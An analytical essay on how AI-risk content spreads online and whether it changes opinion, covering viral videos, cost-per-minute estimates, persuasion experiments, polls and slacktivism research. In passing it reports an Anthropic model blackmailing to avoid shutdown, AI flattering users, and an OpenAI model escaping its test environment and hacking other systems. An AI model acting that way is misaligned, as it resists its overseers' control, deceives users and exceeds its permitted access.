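Smaller creators can reach people the usual channels miss. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok about AI and work, said that about 70% of her audience are women and that it includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She said they might not otherwise hear from AI safety groups.

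An ordinary supporter has a tiny version of the same asset. ControlAI can't post in her family's group chat, and she can.

A video's title and thumbnail can matter as much as its audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk called Species, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. At first hardly anyone watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. 80,000 Hours also tested different titles and thumbnails for its videos, which Messinger calls crucial.

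Spartz's experience involves only one video, which might have recovered anyway, but it shows how competition for clicks changes a message. Most people who share a link on Facebook haven't opened it, so many who share a video like this may be passing on only the word "murder".

### Short clips, memes and repeated exposure

Michaël Trazzi posts short extracts from interviews about AI on TikTok and YouTube. Trazzi (2025), in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok*, says that they reached more than a million people in two weeks, though this too may be a count of views. He gives figures for five clips:

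| Subject of the clip | Views |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT logs not staying private in a lawsuit | 600,000 |
| AI flattering its users | 400,000 |
| An AI model resorting to blackmail | 176,000 |
| AI doing all human jobs | 156,000 |
| AI progress suddenly accelerating | 55,000 |

Among five clips that Trazzi picked as examples, those about everyday problems did better than those about losing control of AI. Five hand-picked clips can't establish a rule, but Trazzi uses the popular subjects to draw people in and hopes they will be more receptive to a warning about safety later.

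Trazzi believes that people need several exposures to the argument before they understand it, let alone act on it. He gives himself as an example. He first heard an interview about AI 2027, then read the scenario, then watched Spartz's video about it and finally the one by 80,000 Hours. Each version made the scenario clearer or more vivid. On this view, a share that nobody clicks on may still do some good by making the next one more familiar.

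The argument resembles the theory of complex contagion, but Trazzi was already interested and went looking for more. TikTok will keep showing AI clips to people like him. Someone who swipes past the first clip will probably see fewer, so ranking software is least likely to provide repeated exposure to the people who most need it. A friend can reach them by bringing the subject up again, but risks annoying them.

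Meme views are much harder to count than video views because people save an image, crop it, add a caption and post it as new, and each copy starts from zero. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI risk memes, so campaigners who recommend them are relying on general evidence about pictures, such as the Twitter records in which the most popular pictures spread mostly through a few large accounts.

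### What a minute of watching is worth

Some donors want to know which creators to fund, and a view count is a poor guide when one video lasts 20 seconds and another two hours. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, propose a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × fraction watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

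The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. The other three are judgements:

- **Qa** is how much the audience matters. An average person counts as 1, and someone with more influence or a more relevant career ahead of them counts for more.
- **Qf** is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety.
- **Qm** is how closely the message matches what the person doing the sum wants to say, from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for the ideal one.

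Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good AI safety channels on YouTube produce about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality, and advertising on YouTube about 8. Videos of 5 to 30 minutes did best, ahead of long podcasts and short clips.

By this measure, one person's share is worth very little. Suppose a supporter persuades four relatives to watch an AI risk video for ten minutes each. If the quality factors multiply to 1, a donor could get the same 40 viewer-minutes from a good channel for between 13 and 27 cents. This comparison leaves out that her relatives may take the video more seriously because she sent it, and that they can ask her about it afterwards. The estimates also describe average past spending, so an extra dollar might buy less viewing time.

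Creators soon disputed the numbers. Trazzi replied that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated viewing time for his TikTok clips by a factor of ten. With his data and their estimate of his costs, the clips produced 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. He also argued that the clips' combined quality score should be about 1 (3 × 0.45 × 0.75) instead of 0.1. Together, the two changes would raise the clips' estimated cost-effectiveness almost ninetyfold, so the ranking depends heavily on whose figures are used.

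The judgements about audiences rest on little data. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience highly after asking about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met nearly all of these people at two gathering places in San Francisco, and everyone he asked said they watched Miles. This is good evidence of what people in those circles watch, but it is weak evidence about the rest of Miles's viewers.

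There is little data on who watches these videos. Messinger says that 80,000 Hours doesn't have good information about its viewers. Trazzi, who provides more than most, reports that a third of his TikTok audience was American, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35, which is older than people might expect on TikTok. He also reports that 15.5% of viewers watched all of his most popular clip, so its 1.4 million views included about 217,000 complete viewings. None of these figures shows how many viewers were already worried about AI.

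The formula also counts a hundred minutes watched by one person the same as one minute watched by each of a hundred people. This favours long videos too much if the first few minutes have most of the effect, and it may undervalue later exposures if Trazzi is right that people need several.

A more basic objection is that people can watch a video without acting on it. When a reader asked what the 80,000 Hours videos were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team had no final measure of success and didn't know how much impact it was having. She thought an hour of watching might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour of reading the organisation's website. The team wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but wasn't sure what.

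*This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, a video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, urged viewers to email their political representatives with a tool that ControlAI had built. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. It would rank far below the AI 2027 video by minutes watched. A supporter who wants her friends to contact a politician might still do better to share it instead, though its viewers may have been unusually keen to begin with.

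### Paid creators and the charge of a campaign

Donor-funded professionals make much of the best-known AI risk content. The AI 2027 video cost about $160,000, including staff time. Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers, told Abramovitch that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they post in that time is about AI's effects on society.

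Critics see an organised campaign. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes the charge against Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He describes Coxon as a long-standing member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has funded much of the work on AI risk. As evidence, he cites a 2021 fellowship at a London institution that had reportedly taken the movement's money, and a scholarship of about $20,000 the following year. He concedes that the exact amount is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

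Johnston replies that the critics are organised too. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets attacking AI safety advocates and found that the attacks surged straight after Coxon's resignation. Much of the posting came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political organisations and the White House. But Johnston searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample doesn't show how common such criticism was among everyone else. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and he accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to reach the public with their message about AI risk.

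Some of this content is funded and coordinated, as critics say, but neither money nor coordination guarantees an audience. ControlAI sponsored *SciShow* but got only 8,000 views on its own channel. Funding a creator also doesn't always mean the creator agrees with the sponsor. Green, whose programme took the sponsorship, said in a statement quoted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that he leans towards thinking it silly to believe that AI would kill everyone.

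The dispute matters to an unpaid supporter mainly because friends who have heard about it may be quicker to suspect that a polished video is part of a paid campaign.

### The posts nobody counts

People know about these posts and videos because they succeeded, or because a journalist compared them with one that did. Even Sharma's post, one of the failures in the comparison with Coxon's, had about a million views. Spartz talks about his video's poor start because it later reached 10 million viewers. ControlAI's figure of 8,000 appeared in a newspaper next to two much larger figures.

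The same bias affects the lessons that creators draw. Messinger credits the AI 2027 video's success to its cinematic look, presenter and strong story, among other things. But the MechaHitler video had the same presenter and production team and got less than a third as many views. Other videos with all these qualities may have failed, and their makers have little reason to publish a retrospective. Trazzi analysed his ten most popular clips, so he left out his clips of 10 to 20 seconds, which he says didn't get many views.

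Buffer found that the median post on X by an account without a subscription gets under 100 views, which is a more useful guide for an ordinary supporter. That figure covers every subject, and AI risk posts could do better or worse. A campaign could find out by asking a few hundred randomly chosen supporters to post about AI risk and collecting all the view counts a week later, including from people reluctant to share theirs.

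## What AI risk content does to opinion

Researchers and campaigners have tested whether AI risk content makes people more worried by showing them articles, videos, headlines and talks, then asking what they thought. Nearly every test found some increase in concern, but the tests with the weakest designs produced the most striking results.

### Asking the same people twice

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes an early test by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks. Georgiadis ran ten online surveys, each testing one real article or video, such as a Vox explainer or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie, on 50 American or Dutch participants. Before and after reading or watching it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

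Participants also ranked events they thought could cause extinction, and by this measure 40% of them became more aware of AI risk. The measure is faulty because it counted anyone who moved AI up the ranking as a success and anyone who moved it down as unaffected. If 60 people in 100 forgot their first ranking, and half of them moved AI up while the other half moved it down, the measure would show a 30% success rate. The average estimate doesn't have this flaw. Videos seemed to work better than articles, but only three of the ten items were videos, so one good clip could explain the difference.

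In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives and 80 paid participants. Each read one of four short texts about AI risk as part of a survey that took three minutes on average. After reading, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

However, Wilson didn't measure how concerned anyone was beforehand. He asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, and offered three answers for an increase (slightly, moderately or much more concerned) but only one for a decrease. A participant who felt much the same but wanted to be helpful could easily choose "slightly". Without the "slightly" answers, the figure falls to 52%. A story about humans gradually losing control to AI scored highest of the four texts, but each text had only 25 readers, so the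 differences could easily be due to chance.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, MIRI's president, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them gave answers before and after the event that could be matched.

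Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

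| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The information claim predicts this pattern, since newcomers have the most to learn. If it holds for shared posts, a supporter should look for friends who haven't heard the argument. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt they had known little before. The decline among experts is based on two people. Forty people filled in the first survey but had no matching second one. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate how persuasive the talk was.

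### Why these increases are probably too large

People who answer the same question before and after hearing a warning can guess what the researcher hopes to find. Giving the same number twice can feel like admitting they weren't listening. Even without that pressure, people who have never thought about extinction may revise their first guess because the survey made them think about it.

A randomly chosen comparison group, like those in the feed experiments, would remove part of this problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that Georgiadis had given another 500 people an article about gardening, and their average estimate had risen from 13.5% to 16.5%. The warnings would account for only 3.8 of the 6.8 points. The real figure is unknown because none of the three studies had such a group.

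*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk as its comparison. This is a closer match than an article about gardening, whose readers would feel no pressure to report more worry about AI. But the study's participants were AI experts, who may react very differently from a sharer's friends.

A comparison group also can't correct for forced exposure, since participants pay attention in a way that a friend scrolling through a feed may not. The Harvard audience spent an evening hearing about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the online survey participants were paid. In an experiment described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), people who watched a political video had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds.

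In the Facebook records from 2014 and 2015, people clicked about 16 times for every 1,000 chances to see a story shared by a friend. If reading an article raised a person's estimate by the full 6.8 points, and only those who clicked were affected, the average across everyone who could have seen the link would rise by about 0.1 points. Headlines might add to that.

### Headlines assigned at random

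In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as many critics fear. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One randomly chosen group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

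The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is as if about one reader in four had moved up one point. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. There was no drop in the larger third experiment. A supporter who posts about extinction therefore probably isn't making her friends care less about bias or misinformation. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about extinction.

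These experiments have weaknesses too. The control group read nothing, so some of the increase may come from people giving the answer that seemed expected after reading the headlines. The participants also came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. One reader of Georgiadis's results noted that 74% of Prolific's American users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump, though Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology. Hoes and Gilardi asked about petitions and policies in some of the experiments, but the main results they report are about beliefs and don't show whether the headlines made anyone more willing to act.

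Even so, this test is the most useful one for judging the effect of ordinary sharing, because most people who see a shared article see only the headline and a line or two of text. But the participants read five headlines, rather than the one that a single share supplies. If each headline contributed equally, one would raise the rating by about 0.05 points.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to a meme, a single sentence sometimes shown with a picture. Of the people who read that AI brings dangers and could "spell the end of humanity", 55% supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such sentence. The sentence made little difference even though the experiment took place before ChatGPT, when the idea was less familiar to most people.

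### Jobs, children and a real incident

Campaigners also want to know which messages would make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

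This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changes minds. All of the messages might persuade people, or none might. The researchers didn't measure whether participants then signed a petition or contacted a politician. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also pull down a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because people disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

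Another problem is that people worried about their jobs might not demand limits on superintelligence. In the researchers' focus groups, people rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even if they did turn to politics, they might ask for wage protection instead. The researchers expect everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader safeguards, but the message test didn't measure whether this happens. Karnofsky's warning applies here too, since a friend may accept only the part of the message that is easiest to agree with.

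A newer test suggests that a message about losing control of AI can still be concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In July, participants heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

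In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of how an OpenAI model had recently escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

The incident may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious ran the two rounds weeks apart instead of assigning people to scripts at random, and it made other changes to the August script, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping a weak argument that AI was making people dumber. Still, the result gives supporters a reason to prioritize sharing reports of things that have happened over executives' predictions.

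People in the July groups also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A supporter who mainly wants her friends to back a particular law may not need to convince them that AI could cause extinction.

Another way to make a danger concrete is to describe how it would affect the reader's own life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this using two topics, cuts to science funding and a cyberattack on satellites. They randomly assigned some people to spend about six minutes writing a story about how the event would affect their own lives, with an AI system's help. Others read an expert's story on the same topic or wrote about something unrelated.

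Personal stories made both dangers feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (s.d.). Support for policies to protect satellites rose by 0.54 s.d., but support for science funding rose by only 0.16 s.d., and the effect on science funding was not significant when compared with unrelated writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. For both subjects, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. This matches the pattern at Harvard, but here people were randomly assigned.

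AI risk wasn't one of the subjects, and writing for six minutes takes far more effort than reading a post. Someone could try something similar in conversation by asking a friend who is a nurse what would happen on her ward if the hospital's AI systems stopped following instructions. It's unclear whether that would make extinction feel closer to her, or only problems with hospital software.

### Polls around the viral posts

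The AI risk posts that spread widely in February and September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment has. If the posts changed public opinion, polls might show it, but few polls asked the same question both before and after the posts spread.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would reduce the number of jobs both before Shumer's essay, in April 2025, and after it, in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, repeated another question from the March poll. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026.

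| View | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | about the same in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

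The rise in worry about jobs fits the theme of Shumer's essay, but it happened over eleven months full of other AI news. The second row, which covers the shortest period around Coxon's thread, shows almost no change. That is some evidence against a large general shift in mood, but the question was about daily life, and someone could start to fear extinction while still finding AI useful at work.

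YouGov's comparison uses the most relevant question but covers more than three years, and concern was already rising before any of the 2026 posts. When YouGov repeated the question later in 2025, more people were worried than in March of that year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) also shows that worry about AI in daily life was growing among young adults before September.

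Neither liberals nor conservatives were clearly more worried in 2023, but by September 2026 the gap between them was 17 points. So worry about AI ending humanity may be starting to split along political lines, as discussion of the Newtown shooting did once it turned to gun control. If that continues, more of a liberal supporter's liberal friends will already agree with her, and her conservative friends may take her posts as a sign of her politics.

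Other figures from September don't establish a jump because they come from different questions. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published eleven months later, is for fear that AI could end humanity, which is a weaker view than thinking that it probably will. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, reports that about two-thirds of people see at least a moderate risk.

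Even a real jump in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon. Hubinger's warning came soon after his, newspapers and television covered both, and the Hugging Face incident was still recent. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a "series of warnings" in a single week. A poll might show that the whole series had an effect, but it couldn't separate the effect of one post from that of the others.

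Polls also miss small changes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The margin is about 5 points for a change between two separate polls of that size. A post could therefore persuade 10 million American adults without producing a clear result. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March, which makes small changes easier to detect, but both rounds came after the February posts and before Coxon's.

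The public may already be concerned enough about AI risk but give it too little priority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, which leaves posts little room to increase support. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June in which only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. MIRI's hope that voters will put pressure on politicians depends more on how many voters prioritize AI than on how many think extinction is likely. The persuasion tests above mostly measured how worried people were, and almost none measured how much the issue mattered to them compared with prices or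 health care.

### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Some people see warnings about extinction as advertising for AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in *Fortune*, communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argues that companies worth enormous sums need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people warning of it may be sincere, but he thinks their warnings help sell AI whether they intend it or not. Coxon had expected this response and wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt."

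The argument is older than Coxon's thread. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace a version of it to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which said that doomsday talk helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. They found no evidence that such talk had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, but critics of the warnings would still need to show that the warnings came before the funding and attracted it.

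It is unclear how many people share Serazio's suspicion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that their technology could destroy humanity. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. For these people, distrusting the companies did not prevent concern about what they are building, and may have added to it.

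None of these polls included a question about whether the warnings were marketing, so they can't show how common that belief is. The executives' warnings didn't move the conservatives in Engagious' July groups, who may have suspected a sales pitch or simply disliked the messengers. Wilson noticed something similar in his own conversations, where telling people that experts were worried worked better on some than on others.

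A supporter should be more credible because she has nothing to sell, but if she reposts an AI executive, a friend who sees the post may judge the executive's credibility instead of hers.

### A post from a friend

None of these studies tested a post about AI risk shared by a friend, and no other study appears to have done so. Participants got articles from a researcher, headlines from a survey page or a talk from a professional advocate. The experiments in which friends did influence each other were about voting or an environmental petition.

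The headline experiments allow a rough guess at the effect of the woman's Facebook post in the earlier example, which 36 friends who weren't worried about AI saw. If they all read the headline as carefully as paid participants and responded as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, their ratings would rise by a combined 1.8 points (36 × 0.05). That is about the same as two friends each moving up one step on a five-step scale, or one friend if only half of them noticed the headline. This counts small shifts that may fade within days, so it isn't comparable to the earlier estimate of one changed mind for every 37 posts. It also assumes that seeing her name on the post makes no difference.

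Wilson's pilot comes closest to the real situation, because 20 of his participants knew him. But they had volunteered to help him with a survey, and he combined their answers with those of 80 strangers. He also writes that longer pieces about AI risk seemed to strongly influence the friends and relatives he "could convince to read" them, but he doesn't say how many he couldn't convince.

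## What sharing does to the person who shares

Sharing a post about AI risk may affect what the sharer does next, even if it moves none of her friends. She may feel that she has done her part and never write to her representative, or she may begin to think of herself as someone who works on the problem and do more.

### Looking good or staying consistent

Psychologists have reasons to expect that sharing could make someone either less or more likely to do something harder later. If people support a cause partly to look good, an easy public gesture can satisfy that wish and leave them with less reason to do more. This is the usual explanation for slacktivism. But people also like to act consistently. In the *foot-in-the-door effect*, someone who freely agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a bigger one.

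Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza tested these ideas in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). They asked some people to wear a pin for a cause where others could see it, and gave other people the pin in an envelope. Those who showed their support publicly later helped less than those who did so privately. The gap narrowed when people felt close to the cause or thought about the values they shared with it.

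This may be bad news for sharers, because a Facebook post is very public, but they also need to know how posting compares with doing nothing. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, point out that two of the 2014 studies found no significant difference between people who gave token support and a control group that gave none. The public pin may simply have done less good than the private one.

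Moussaoui and colleagues suspected the outcome depends on a person's motive. In three experiments on blood donation, they had people read a story about either helping an old person or impressing a job interviewer, then asked some of them for a small act of support.

| Participants | Small act | Effect after the story about helping | Effect after the story about impressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 students | Accepting a badge | Four times the odds of volunteering | Not significant |
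| 145 people online | Writing a slogan | Not significant | Not significant |
| 154 people on a campus | Writing a slogan | Not significant | One tenth of the odds of giving blood |

The two striking results point in the directions the researchers predicted, but each appeared in only one experiment. The estimated drop in blood donation is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.01 to 0.93. When the researchers pooled the three experiments, they couldn't rule out zero effect for either motive. The stories also may not have changed people's motives much, since the job interview story in the second experiment did not make readers significantly keener to impress.

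*Substitute or stepping stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015) found more support for the slacktivism theory. In three experiments with people who cared about protecting the environment, easy online actions made participants less willing to attend a panel discussion or a demonstration and less likely to sign a petition. Participants thought their online action had already contributed substantially to the group's success, and this belief, rather than vanity, seems to have been the reason.

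This could be a problem for campaigns that encourage newcomers by telling them how much their actions matter, because a supporter who believes her repost matters a lot may conclude that she has done enough. However, the experiments had only 76, 59 and 48 participants. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, even the largest could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 standard deviations or larger, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to overestimate it.

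The experiment closest to sharing an AI risk video had the opposite result. Lane and Dal Cin had people share a video about a social cause in a simulated Facebook app, either publicly on their own wall or anonymously. Those who shared publicly were more willing to volunteer for a related cause afterwards. The University of Michigan's *Study challenges 'slacktivism' among young adults* presents this as evidence against the popular image of young people as slacktivists. But Lane and Dal Cin measured willingness to volunteer rather than actual volunteering, and because both groups shared the video, the experiment doesn't show how sharing compares with not sharing.

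Public sharing affected only people who rarely used social media for causes. If the same is true of AI risk, someone's first post may get them more involved, but their fiftieth probably won't.

### A million members and $90,776

Many online supporters of a cause go on to do little for it, as records from one large campaign show. Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, analysed the Save Darfur Cause, a Facebook group that campaigned against atrocities in western Sudan. Members could donate through the page and invite others to join. By January 2010, the group had 1,174,612 members, who had given a total of $90,776, an average of less than eight cents each.

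Lewis and colleagues looked separately at members who joined in the first 689 days, to avoid counting people who had only just joined. Of these, 99.76% never donated through the page and 72% never recruited anyone. Mailed appeals typically bring donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, and Save Darfur raised more than $1 million by mail in the 2008 fiscal year. The comparison slightly favors mail, because charities often write to people who have given before.

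The group was much better at attracting members than at raising money. About 81% of members had joined through another member, so its reproduction number, the average number of people each member brought in, was 0.81. The figure was about 0.12 for the Twitter links that Bakshy and colleagues traced. But the most influential 1% of members, together with everyone they brought in directly or through others, made up 63% of the group.

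These records can't show whether joining the group made people less likely to give, because they include only people who joined. Members who donated were more than twice as likely to recruit others as those who didn't. This is evidence against the idea that one kind of help simply replaces another, though the most committed members would probably have done both anyway. Some members may also have given money or time elsewhere.

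Lewis and colleagues suggest another reason for doing little. The page showed how many members it had, so anyone who saw a million other supporters could assume her own contribution wasn't needed. Someone who reposts a warning that already has 173 million views might reason the same way.

The people a sharer recruits may also be less committed than those who find the cause themselves. Members who joined independently had about 3.6 times the odds of donating as those who were invited. Among invited members, the odds of donating were about seven times as high if the person who invited them had also donated. Donors may have set an example, or they may have invited friends who were already generous.

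### Why people who post are more active

Survey evidence on people who post is more favourable. *Social media use and participation* (Boulianne, 2015) combined 36 studies of whether people who use social media more also vote, protest, volunteer or take part in public life in other ways. Of the 170 results, 82% were positive and about half were statistically significant. Another review by Boulianne found that the link was strongest for expressing political views on social media, and about as large as the link between education and participation. *Young People, Digital Media, and Engagement*, which covers 106 surveys of young people, also reports a very strong relationship between online acts, such as signing petitions, and offline political activity.

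These correlations could exist even if posting changed nothing. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are keen on politics, and 60% of them post about it and 50% write to a politician. Of the other 800, 10% post and 5% write to a politician. Within each group, people who post are as likely to write to a politician as people who don't. Across the whole town, however, 32% of people who post also write to a politician, compared with 9.5% of people who don't post, because keen people are more likely to do both.

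| | Number of people | Number who write to a politician | Percentage who write |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who post | 200 | 64 | 32% |
| People who don't post | 800 | 76 | 9.5% |

A survey of this town would find that people who post are more than three times as likely to write to a politician as people who don't, but only because keen people do more of both.

Participation can also lead to posting, since someone who has been to a protest has something to post about. *Panel studies*, which question the same people more than once, can help show which came first. Boulianne found only six of them in 2015, and 57% of their results showed a positive link, compared with 86% in surveys that questioned people once. If posting and participation were unrelated, about half the results would be positive by chance.

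Five years later, there were enough panel studies for a more direct test. Oser and Boulianne (2020) reviewed 38 of them in *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation* and found stronger evidence that participation leads to digital media use than the reverse. This suggests that many people who share AI risk posts were probably active already. But the review counted activities such as reading news online as well as expressing opinions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. A change in interest can also distort the results of panel studies. Someone who becomes frightened of AI in September may start posting in October and join a campaign in November, even if posting had no effect on their decision to join.

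### Posting as a way to cope

Fear may make people more likely to share. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Anxious but Posting?* describes an experiment by Isabelle Freiling and Anja Stevic with 523 American social media users. Participants spent two minutes writing about a personal experience that made them feel anxious or relaxed. They then read about the benefits or the risks of discussing gun laws on social media and rated how likely they were to post or join in.

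Anxious participants were more likely to say they would share. Expecting benefits such as support and connection also made people more willing, whereas expecting criticism had no significant effect. Freiling and Stevic suggest that sharing helps people cope with worry, express themselves and find others who feel the same way.

Since the writing task wasn't about gun laws, the result suggests that anxiety from one part of life can affect what someone posts about another part. But the experiment measured intentions rather than actual posts. It also didn't measure whether posting makes people feel better, so coping is a plausible but untested explanation.

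If the explanation is right, a worried person may share an article about AI partly to comfort herself. That comfort is a real benefit even if the post changes nobody's mind. But that motive makes her urge to post a poor guide to whether the post will be useful to others. She may most want to share an article that frightens her, whether or not it explains the risk well or suggests anything to do.

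Relief could also take away her motivation to do more. The climate experiment in which willingness to share rose and effort fell can't show whether it does. But a sharer who is looking for company may find it. If a friend replies that she is worried too, they might go to a campaign meeting that neither would have attended alone.

### What people did after seeing AI risk content

AI risk campaigns have counted some of the actions their audiences took. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to contact American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent more than 160,000 messages, an average of about five each. ControlAI later put the total at over 195,000.

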